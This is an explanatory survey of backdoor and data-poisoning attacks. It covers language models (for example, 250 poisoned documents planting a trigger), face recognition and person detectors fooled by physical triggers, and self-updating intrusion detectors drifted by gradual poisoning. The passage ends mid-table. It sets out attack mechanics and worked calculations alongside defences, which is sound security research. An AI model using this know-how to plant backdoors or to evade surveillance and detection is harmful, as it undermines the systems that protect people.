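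A classifier with one adjustable weight shows why a backdoor may need so few examples. Take a logistic classifier that decides whether a face belongs to a certain cleared employee, whom the attacker wants to impersonate. It computes log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Honest training has already taught it to give every other face log-odds of $-4$, a probability of 1.8%. The attacker now adds photographs of other people wearing green glasses, labelled with the employee's name, and no honest photograph shows such glasses:

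$$z = -4 + w\,s, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The feature $s$ is 1 if the glasses are present and 0 if they aren't, and their weight $w$ starts at 0. After each example, training changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = 0.1\,(y - p)\,s$$

where 0.1 is the learning rate and $y$ is the label, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The first poisoned photograph has $y = 1$, $s = 1$ and $p = 0.018$, so the weight rises by $0.1 \times 0.982 = 0.098$. The second adds almost as much. As $p$ grows, the classifier is less wrong about the poisoned photographs and the steps get smaller.

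| Poisoned presentations | Weight $w$ | Log-odds for a stranger in the glasses | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.97 | −3.03 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.90 | −2.10 | 11% |
| 30 | 2.74 | −1.26 | 22% |
| 40 | 3.46 | −0.54 | 37% |
| 50 | 4.03 | +0.03 | 51% |

Treating the steps as continuous gives the same number without a table. Since $1-p = 1/(1+e^{\,w-4})$, the number of presentations that it takes to reach $w = 4$ is

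$$n \approx \int_0^4 \frac{dw}{0.1\,(1-p)} = 10\int_0^4 \big(1+e^{\,w-4}\big)\,dw = 10\,\big(5 - e^{-4}\big) \approx 50$$

A clean photograph has $s = 0$, so $\Delta w = 0$ whatever its label. The attacker therefore needs 50 presentations whether the training set contains a thousand clean photographs or a billion. Ten poisoned photographs provide these if the training program goes through the data five times. Raising the probability to 90% takes about 150 presentations.

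Real training differs from this example in several ways. The $-4$ here is fixed, but in a real network the poisoned examples would also raise the probability of "yes" for people without glasses, and clean examples would have to push it back down. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the decay is strong enough, the amount of clean data does matter. Suppose that 10,000 clean photographs come between one poisoned photograph and the next, and that each step shrinks the weight by a hundred-thousandth of its value. The weight then loses about a tenth of its value in each gap and gains at most 0.1 from each poisoned photograph. It stops growing near 1, where a stranger in the glasses has a 5% chance of a "yes".

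The toy also provides a ready-made glasses detector, while a real network has to build one from pixels, and it assumes that nothing in the honest photographs resembles the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve exactly a slightly larger model, a single neuron, without that second assumption. Their clean examples vary at random in the trigger's direction as well, so any weight on the trigger causes some errors on clean data, and the poison rate $\pi$ comes back into the answer. For a given success rate, the strength $\alpha$ of the trigger has to grow as $\pi$ shrinks:

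$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}\ \text{ (fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}\ \text{ (learned features)}$$

If the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, a model with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while a model that can learn a new feature needs one only about three times as strong, because part of it learns to detect the trigger. Seddik and Seddik found the same ordering when they trained networks on small pictures of digits, clothes and objects. The flexibility that makes neural networks useful therefore also lets backdoors work with weaker triggers, and a calculation based on a linear model like the toy model can underestimate the danger.

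### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested what happens in real language models when the amount of clean data grows and the amount of poison doesn't. The team, mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text.

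The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short made-up tag, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the tag and normal text otherwise.

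The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the tag, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible breakdown. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

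Experiments that needed less computing gave the same result for other behaviours. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after three invented Latin words. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed, regardless of the rate. In fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Using a hundred times more clean data also made little difference to the success of this attack.

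Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their results. For fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By their formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by about a sixth. They caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well and that small changes to the data can alter the result.

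The toy model is only partly right. It predicts that a lower learning rate calls for more poison, which the researchers confirmed. But when they cut GPT-3.5's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90, not to the 320 the toy model would predict. They also found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the rule. Most importantly, clean examples never weaken a backdoor in the toy model, but when the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

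### What the number 250 leaves open

In announcing the study, Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Gibberish is convenient for researchers because they can measure it without further training, but an agency's analysts would notice it immediately. If a report summariser produced gibberish whenever a certain ship came up, someone would read the original report. A backdoor that made it leave the ship out of an otherwise good summary would be much more useful to an enemy, but Souly and colleagues did not test anything so subtle.

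The researchers didn't test realistic safety training either. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models with a backdoor that made them switch to German on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training against bad behaviour. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a hundred such examples reduced it to below 30% for GPT-3.5. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they addressed the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced, which a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does could only do by luck.

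Two papers from 2026 tested whether backdoors survive further stages of standard training, and got different results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a backdoor for harmful answers, planted during fine-tuning with a poison rate of 2%. It worked more than 90% of the time until the researchers applied clean preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. After that, a separate scoring model could no longer distinguish answers to prompts with the trigger from answers to prompts without it.

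*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies models that turn a user's request into computer commands. The attackers plant a backdoor in the first stage of training, before clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three later stages in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when the poisoned documents stated the backdoor's rule. The backdoor was much weaker when the documents only demonstrated the rule. Preference training left the backdoor's success rate almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered it modestly.

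The disagreement may arise because preference training usually targets harmful answers directly and may not change how a model handles computer commands. The survival at 0.1% doesn't show whether a backdoor from 250 documents would last, because 0.1% is a much larger dose. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, it amounts to about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. At the rates estimated for comments under web articles, an attacker would have to post nearly 4 million comments to place that many documents, compared with 6,300 to place 250. A botnet might be able to post that many, but filters and moderators would have many more chances to notice.

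Other experiments support the rule that the count of poisoned examples matters more than the rate, though with very different counts. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, success depended on the run's random starting conditions. There was also an upper limit on how many poisoned examples the attackers could use, because the model began to misbehave without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The toy does not show this effect because it fixes the log-odds at $-4$.

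*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports much lower numbers of poisoned examples for adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a finished language model. The backdoor became reliable with 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and with 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% however many poisoned examples the researchers used.

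A more complex trigger can also be harder for a model to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers of up to ten phrases that must all appear in the same text. An attacker might want such a trigger because people are unlikely to set it off by accident. With nine phrases, the model failed to learn the trigger from 10,000 samples in some training runs, and with ten phrases it failed in most of them.

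Larger models are not always easier to backdoor, either. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares several behaviours in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and finds no consistent pattern. A backdoor that makes the model misclassify text worked nearly every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2–15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the same Llama model was among the easiest to backdoor into complying with harmful requests. A backdoor that changes the tone in which a model writes about something worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion. An attacker who has tested a backdoor on one model therefore can't assume that the same number of examples will work on another, and a supplier can't treat any particular number as safe.

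## Hidden triggers in face recognition and video surveillance

A surveillance camera feeds a chain of models, each with its own training data, so an attacker has more than one place to plant a backdoor. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such chains under 15 attack scenarios and found that a single backdoored model is enough to compromise the whole face recognition system. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked one model at a time, without checking whether the backdoor still worked in the full chain.

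### The parts of a camera system

A detector finds each face in the picture and marks the position of the eyes, nose and mouth. An ordinary program uses these positions to turn the face upright and crop it. A liveness check, also called anti-spoofing, then checks whether the camera is viewing a living person or a photograph or screen. An extractor turns the face into a template, and a matcher compares it with the enrolled templates. In the systems that Le Roux and colleagues describe, the matcher only measures the distance between templates and is not trained, though someone could still tamper with the templates.

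| Part | What a backdoor could do | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Ignore anyone who carries the trigger | Missed detection |
| Detector | Report a face that isn't there, or misplace the eyes and mouth | Either, depending on the later parts |
| Liveness check | Accept a photograph or screen as a living face | False match, if the picture shows an enrolled person |
| Extractor | Give everyone who carries the trigger a similar template | False match with anyone enrolled with the trigger; missed detection of anyone enrolled without it |

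A backdoor in the detector leaves the least evidence. If the detector ignores a traveller's face, the software makes no template and calculates no score, so even a complete matcher log would contain nothing about that traveller. The only sign would be a face count that is one too low, which an operator could notice only by counting people separately.

A backdoor in the liveness check mainly helps people impersonating someone else, for example at an automatic gate. It does little for a wanted traveller trying to avoid a match.

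### A detector that misses one T-shirt

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, made person detectors ignore anyone wearing a particular T-shirt, bought online for about $3.50. Earlier backdoors in detectors, like the one for stop signs in *BadNets*, changed the label the model gave an object. Hiding a person is harder because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each person, and the backdoor has to suppress all of them.

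The researchers added about 500 poisoned pictures to a public training set of 14,000, a poison rate of about 3%. The annotations in these pictures marked everyone except the person in the shirt. The researchers then tested the detectors on 19 short videos (about 11,800 frames), which they shot indoors, outdoors, at the entrance to an underground car park and in a crowded canteen. The people who wore the shirt in the main tests did not appear in the training pictures.

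Three popular detectors (Yolo-V3, Yolo-V4 and CenterNet) missed the wearer in 98–99% of frames, averaged over the main videos. Their performance on ordinary pictures hardly changed. For example, Yolo-V3 scored 86.14 on the standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 86.19 for a clean version. In earlier studies, which used different footage, printed patches hid people from an unpoisoned detector in only 17–64% of cases.

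The attack mostly failed against a fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. During training, it learns what background looks like from a random selection of regions, and few of these contained the unmarked wearer. Poisoned data alone hid the wearer in 14% of frames on average, and in under 6% in most videos. When the researchers also changed the training procedure, the average rose to 94%. A contractor who trains this detector for a customer could therefore have succeeded where someone who can only supply pictures would have failed.

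Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when a customer downloads a backdoored detector and trains it further on clean pictures to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%, with rates for individual videos ranging from 53% to 100%.

A reviewer of Ma and colleagues' poisoned pictures could have noticed that one person had no bounding box. *TransCAB* (2022) removed this weakness by using poisoned pictures whose annotations look correct, which is the equivalent of clean-label poisoning for a detector.

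*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) tested a backdoor triggered by a pattern on clothing, varying the share of training data that was poisoned. The attack succeeded 58% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, 85% with 5%, and 90% with 50%. An attacker therefore gains little by poisoning more than a few per cent of the data, at least for this detector and trigger.

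### Passing off a photograph as a living face

Poisoning a liveness check seems to take far more data. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make a check accept one particular recording of a person's face, shown on a screen, while still rejecting other fakes. They hid features of that recording in pictures of living people, which kept their correct label and looked almost unchanged. They tested the attack on two detection methods, using two public collections with a total of nearly 10,000 videos of 220 people.

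| Collection and method | Poison rate | Average error before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% → 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% → 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% → 8.0% | 43% |

The average error combines living faces that the check rejects and fakes that it accepts. In the first of these tests it rose by half, according to Iwamatsu and colleagues' table, although they write that it hardly changed. A careful buyer would notice a rise that large. In the other two rows the error stayed level. The results also depended on the detection method. In the SiW test where the attack fully succeeded against PatchNet, the researchers could not raise its success rate against STDN without also raising STDN's error.

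They call the attack a realistic threat, which is true if the attacker is a disloyal employee or a dishonest supplier of training data, who could replace half of a collection. An outsider who contributes a few pictures could not come close to these rates.

### Recognising a fixed list of people

The first experiments on poisoned face recognition attacked classifiers, which choose one name from a fixed list. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their attacker did not know the network's design or its training data, and could only add a few pictures with false names.

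In one attack, researchers took a single photograph of one person and added five slightly noisy copies to a face recognition network's training data under another person's name. In ten trials with different photographs, the network always gave the wrong name to the original and to fresh noisy copies. This attack works only for the chosen photograph. A second attack used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so it can work for anyone who wears them. Adding 57 poisoned pictures, about 0.01% of the training data, gave a success rate of about 90%. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.8% for a clean network. Different glasses did not activate the backdoor.

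Those glasses were only digital images that software had pasted onto faces. When Chen and colleagues used real glasses, the results varied much more from person to person. They photographed five friends from five angles, first in sunglasses and then in reading glasses. With sunglasses, two of the five people fooled the network in every photograph after 40 poisoned pictures, while the other three still failed in some photographs after 200. Reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned pictures, the researchers reported only a success rate of at least 20% for every person, or one of the five photographs.

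In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested real objects as triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, stickers, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then retrained the last two layers of three face recognition networks on these ten people, with a quarter of the training pictures poisoned.

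| Network | Success with the six other objects | Success with earrings | Accuracy on ordinary faces with the six other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98–100% | 69% | 98–100% |
| ResNet50 | 95–100% | 58% | 90–100% |
| DenseNet | 81–98% | 85% | 90–99% |

The clean networks were 99–100% accurate. Wenger and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is true for VGG16, but most of the objects lowered DenseNet's accuracy by at least six points. Buyers might well reject a network that fails to recognise one in ten of their staff.

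The earrings failed because people wear them at the edge of the face, and the networks relied mostly on the middle. When the researchers edited the pictures to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%, and moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate to 81%. A system that crops faces tightly, as many do before matching, would remove some objects from the picture.

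Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control 15–25% of the training data, more than a thousand times the rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But Wenger and colleagues used only about 430 clean pictures, so their range amounts to about 76 to 143 poisoned pictures, and the counts in the two studies are similar. This fits the finding from language models that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the training data.

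In a further test, Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures to the list. Their attacker controlled only the pictures of the original ten people, poisoned a quarter of those pictures, and tried to make the network mistake the wearer for one of the public figures. Five of the six objects still worked at least 85% of the time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%.

### Matching against a watchlist

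A border camera does not choose from a fixed list. If $\varphi(x)$ is the template of a face $x$, the two kinds of system make their decisions as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Fixed list:}\quad & \text{choose the person } k \text{ with the largest } w_k \cdot \varphi(x) \\
\text{Watchlist:}\quad & \text{send an alert if } \cos\big(\varphi(x),\, \varphi(e_j)\big) > t \text{ for some enrolled face } e_j
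\end{aligned}$$

The weights $w_k$ describe person $k$, and the network learns them from labelled pictures of that person. An attacker can therefore poison the classifier with pictures labelled with the victim's name. A watchlist system, which researchers call an open-set system, has no such weights, because the agency enrols its own list of people after the supplier has trained the extractor. The attacker cannot teach the network to associate green glasses with a particular wanted man if nobody knew during training that he would be on the list.

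The attacker can still teach the extractor to give every face in green glasses nearly the same template. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a template is an arrow on a flat sheet of paper, and the similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. With a threshold of 0.64, two faces match if their arrows are within about 50° of each other. The arrow for a wanted woman's watchlist photograph points at 0°, and the arrow for her face at the camera points at 30°. The similarity is 0.87, so the officer gets an alert.

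The poisoned extractor maps any face in green glasses to a vector at about 120°. If the woman wears them, her similarity to her own photograph falls to −0.5 and she passes without an alert. She needs no accomplice inside the agency, because the agency's photograph shows her without glasses.

An attacker needs an accomplice to get a false match. Suppose the accomplice is an employee who wears the glasses when enrolling for a secure building, and the stored template points at 118°. A stranger who arrives in the same glasses is mapped to 125°, only 7° away. The similarity is 0.99, so the system opens the door.

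Le Roux and colleagues tested this second scheme but did not study missed detections. The scheme requires an insider to enrol with the trigger, which is easier at an office than on a watchlist, where the authority chooses the photographs. If a watchlist photograph did contain the trigger, everyone who wore the trigger past the camera would set off an alert, which might suit an attacker who wants officers to stop trusting the system. Le Roux and colleagues also tried a "master face" backdoor, which would match many enrolled people without an insider's help, and confirmed that it has limitations.

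Researchers disagree about whether poisoned data alone can plant a hidden trigger in a face recognition system. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, point out that most earlier work attacked systems that recognize a fixed list of people, which practical systems usually don't do. In supplementary experiments, they trained backdoors into a classifier and then used it for open-set recognition, where the system also encounters people it wasn't trained on. It made so many errors on ordinary faces that they doubt anyone would use it, and the backdoor itself worked poorly. They obtained effective backdoors with a new loss function, which only someone who controls the training can use.

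In a paper accepted by the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, Le Roux and colleagues report that they installed a backdoor using only poisoned data. Their extractors used large-margin losses, which push the templates of different people well apart and are common in current face recognition. The two results may differ because of the training method. If so, an attacker who can only supply pictures also depends on the supplier's choice of training method.

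### Triggers that look natural

A person reviewing pictures may overlook makeup but would notice a sticker. *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses software that copies a style of makeup from one face to another, and assumes an attacker who can query the network and poison part of its training data. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) describe a man whom the system recognises correctly until he puts on the makeup, and then mistakes for somebody else. The makeup gives him the other person's access, and a test with his bare face would not reveal the trigger.

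Their proposed defence shows each picture to five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, and treats it as suspicious if at least three detect a trigger. A second program then makes small, calculated changes to the picture to cancel the trigger's effect, so the system does not have to turn away legitimate users flagged by mistake. The researchers report 100% accuracy in finding and correcting poisoned images in three collections.

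The majority vote is more accurate than a single model only if the models make different mistakes. If five models were each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But five models trained on much the same web pages might all overlook the same makeup, and the majority would then do no better than any one of them. Makeup, glasses and hats are also ordinary things to wear, and there are far more of them in a port or on a street than in a laboratory collection.

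An attacker who publishes a model instead of data has more freedom. *FIDA* (2026) describes an attacker who retrains a general-purpose face network to add a backdoor before releasing it. The attacker intends the trigger to cause wrong answers in any classifier that buyers later train on the network, despite knowing nothing about those classifiers.

### What the camera does to a trigger

Distance reduces the number of pixels that show a physical trigger. Poor light hides its colours and edges, and a steep angle distorts it or puts it out of sight. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the literature that physical triggers can work very well in many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

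The success of Ma and colleagues' T-shirt backdoor varied with the scene. With the first version, Yolo-V3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average, but in only 58% in one crowded outdoor scene and 67% in one indoor scene. After the researchers added 50 poisoned pictures taken in poor light and from a long distance, the average rose to 98%. Those pictures apparently addressed the conditions in which the first version had done badly, so the higher figure applies to an attacker who can anticipate what the camera will see. Even then, nobody in the videos was more than about ten metres from the camera.

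The shirt also stopped working when the wearer turned around. In one video, people walked away from the camera with the print out of view, and the detector found all of them. Ma and colleagues recorded this as "not applicable" and left it out of the average because the trigger was not visible, but it would have been a failure for somebody trying to get through a building unseen. Their reported 100% for CenterNet in a video where the wearer turns a full circle presumably leaves out the frames that show his back, since they also report that the detectors found him from behind.

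Wenger and colleagues blurred their test photographs, compressed them and added noise to imitate poor cameras and slow connections. Sunglasses and the bandana still worked as triggers when the images were bad enough to reduce ordinary accuracy. Some smaller objects lost their effect at about the same pace as the network lost accuracy. Compression therefore offers little protection, since a setting strong enough to stop the trigger may also stop the system from recognising anyone.

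A backdoor that responds only to an exact pattern is less likely to be set off by accident, but more likely to fail in bad conditions. Ma and colleagues' detectors still detected people who wore the same shirt in other colours. That helps the attacker stay hidden, but suggests that a camera that switches to black and white at night could defeat the backdoor. *Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoors in face recognition, notes that earlier tests used identical triggers in training and in use, but that the practical danger depends on how the network responds to approximate ones.

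### Many frames and several cameras

Hiding a person from a detector is harder in video because each frame is another chance to detect them. In one 14-second outdoor video, Yolo-V3 missed the wearer in 96.9% of frames. At 60 frames a second, it still detected him in about 26 frames. A system that reports any single detection would have caught him, but one that requires detections in many successive frames might not have. After the further training on clean pictures, the backdoor worked in 79% of frames, so the wearer would have been detected about 13 times a second on average.

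For a false match, the attacker may need only one good frame. More frames and more cameras can therefore help against one type of error and make the other worse. If a backdoor hides a person from one camera with probability $m$, or causes a false match at one camera with probability $q$, then over $k$ independent cameras:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m^k, \qquad P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

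If each of three cameras independently misses the person with probability $m = 0.79$, all three miss 49% of the time. If each independently makes a false match with probability $q = 0.3$, at least one does so 66% of the time. Real cameras are not independent, because an agency usually runs the same model on all of them, so a trigger that works on one may well work on the next. Multiple cameras are most useful when they look from different directions, so that at least one sees the wearer's back.

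Some surveillance systems also connect sightings of the same person at different cameras, a task called re-identification. A backdoor in the re-identification model could join two people's movements into one track or split one person's track in two. This would create a false record of a person's movements rather than a single false alert, and an analyst would have to review the footage to find the error.

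### From volunteers to an installed system

Most of these experiments used a few volunteers and a good phone camera held at a convenient height. Ma and colleagues filmed with an iPhone, and Wenger and colleagues took photographs with a Samsung phone. A fixed camera under a station roof captures smaller faces from above, often blocked from view by other people. An attacker who has never seen its footage would have to guess those conditions when preparing the poisoned pictures, and could not safely test the result.

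*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require changes to the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often don't know which system they face and have no authority to alter the data behind its pretrained models. This objection is fair for an outsider who wants to fool one particular camera, but it applies less to an employee of the supplier, or to someone who poisons a public dataset and waits to see who uses it.

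The amount of data an attack needs also affects who could carry it out. Wenger and colleagues started from networks trained on the VGGFace face collection. At the prices Carlini and colleagues found, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 4,400 pictures in the original version of VGGFace. That is many more than the 57 pictures Chen and colleagues needed to fool a classifier with a fixed list, though a watchlist system is a harder target. It is far less than the half of a training set that Iwamatsu and colleagues replaced to fool a liveness check. An attacker would almost certainly need an insider to replace that much.

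## Detectors that retrain on what they watch

Many security systems keep learning after installation. They retrain on the traffic, files or faces they check, so an attacker can supply training data by using the system, without access to the supplier's data or help from an insider.

### Why these systems update themselves

Normal network traffic changes with the time of day and the programs people run, and attacks change too. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained a record 48,185 entries in 2025 (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*). A detector trained on old traffic misses more and more attacks without any sign of it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this drift in traffic as permanent and partly caused by attackers.

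A monitored system can change so much over time that its detector stops working. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* cites two recordings made at different times in the same industrial test plant. A detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until it was retrained.

A self-updating detector compares each new input with its model of what is normal. If the input is close enough, the detector accepts it, adds it to the training data and adjusts the model. It then uses the adjusted model to judge the next input. When human labels are scarce, some detectors generate their own, as *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes. An attack that a detector misses can then become a training example of normal traffic.

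### Moving a running mean

Suppose an intrusion detector measures one quantity for each connection, such as the megabytes it sends. The detector keeps a running mean $m$, which starts at 100, and accepts any value up to 20 above it. After accepting a value $x$, it moves the mean 5% of the way towards that value:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.05\,(x - m)$$

An intruder is planning a connection that measures 200, which would set off an alarm today. He first sends one that measures 119. The detector accepts it, and the mean rises by $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$ to 100.95. Next he sends 119.95, and so on, always 19 above the mean. After $k$ connections the mean is $100 + 0.95k$. The detector will accept 200 once the mean reaches 180:

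$$k \ge \frac{180-100}{0.95} \approx 84.2$$

After 85 updates the mean is 180.75, and the intruder can send his 200. None of the 85 connections set off an alarm.

This assumes that the intruder sends all the traffic. If he sends only a share $\nu$ and honest connections always measure 100, each honest connection pulls the mean back by 5% of the distance it has moved. The two effects balance on average when

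$$0.95\,\nu = 0.05\,(1-\nu)(m-100), \quad\text{so}\quad m = 100 + 19\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

| Intruder's share of connections | Where the mean settles | Updates until the detector accepts 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | It keeps rising | 85 |
| 90% | 271 | about 126 |
| 50% | 119 | never |
| 10% | 102 | never |

The intruder needs to supply about 81% of the traffic to get a value of 200 accepted. He would need less if the detector also rejected values more than 20 *below* the mean, because once the mean passed 120, the detector would reject honest connections and they would no longer pull the mean back down. But every honest connection would then set off an alarm, which would be hard to overlook.

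A fixed reference set stops the attack regardless of the intruder's share. The company keeps a set of checked connections with a mean of 100, and the detector rejects any update that would move the running mean more than 10 away from it, so it never accepts a value above 130. With a rate limit that lets the mean rise by at most 1 a day, the intruder needs 80 days, so a patient one still succeeds unless somebody looks at the mean in the meantime. A limit on the total rise between two human reviews stops the intruder, provided that the reviewer recognises the rise as suspicious.

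Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a manual for a detection tool, recommends that operators monitor how fast the baseline moves, freeze updates when it drifts oddly, and have an analyst approve large changes. These measures also delay the detector's adjustment to legitimate changes. If ordinary connections really grow to 150, the company gets false alarms until someone approves a new reference set.

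### Tests on network traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this attack for detectors that measure many quantities at once. Such a detector accepts everything within a certain distance, the radius, of the average of its training data. If $D$ is how many radii the average has moved after $i$ malicious inputs, and $n$ is the number of examples the detector keeps, then:

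$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Fixed number of examples:}\quad & D = i/n \\
\text{Keeps every example:}\quad & D \le \ln(1 + i/n) \\
\text{Intruder sends only a share } \nu \text{:}\quad & D \le \nu/(1-\nu)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line assumes that $n$ counts the examples at the start. Moving 5% of the way at each update corresponds to $n = 20$. If the detector in the example began with 20 values and averaged every value it accepted, the intruder would need more than 1,300 connections instead of 85. But that detector would respond more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

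Kloft and Laskov applied the theory to 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They calculated that an intruder would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. This is much less than 81% because the real attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, while a value of 200 in the example is four radii outside. They also simulated one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, and it succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

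As Kloft and Laskov note, an attacker would have to send a great many requests to make up 5% of the traffic to a popular website, but on a little-used internal server a handful might be enough. They also assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state, on the grounds that he can eavesdrop on the traffic it learns from. As a defence, they suggest holding new data back, for example for a day, and switching off updates if the false alarm rate gets too high. In their tests, 0.5% was a reasonable limit for a detector that normally raised false alarms on 0.1% of honest requests.

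*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier experimental attack on a detector that monitored a whole network. The experiment used traffic measurements from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns in which traffic on different links usually rises and falls together, and it raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit those patterns.

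The attacker controlled one hub and planned to flood a route with traffic the following week. During the week the detector was learning from, he added useless traffic to that route, mostly when traffic was already heavy, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. With 4% more traffic on the links along the route, it missed twice as many, and with 10% more it missed 24%. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

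Giving the detector more patterns to learn did not help. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for this kind of detector, an early example of robust training.

### Faces that replace themselves

Some face recognition systems add a new picture to a person's template after each successful match. Apple's Face ID does this to keep up with changes in the owner's appearance. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) examines how an attacker could use these updates to get his own face accepted.

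The attacker starts with one photograph of the victim. He designs coloured glasses that make him look enough like the victim for the network to match them, but slightly more like himself than the victim does. The system accepts him and adds the new picture to the victim's template. He then makes new glasses that bring him a little closer to his real appearance, and repeats this until the system accepts him without glasses. The victim can still get in, so nobody has a reason to repeat the enrolment.

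Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten enrolled photographs per victim. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The table shows the success rate for one network, FaceNet, after one, three and ten poisoned pictures.

| How the system compares a new face with the template | 1 picture | 3 pictures | 10 pictures |
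|---|---|---|---|
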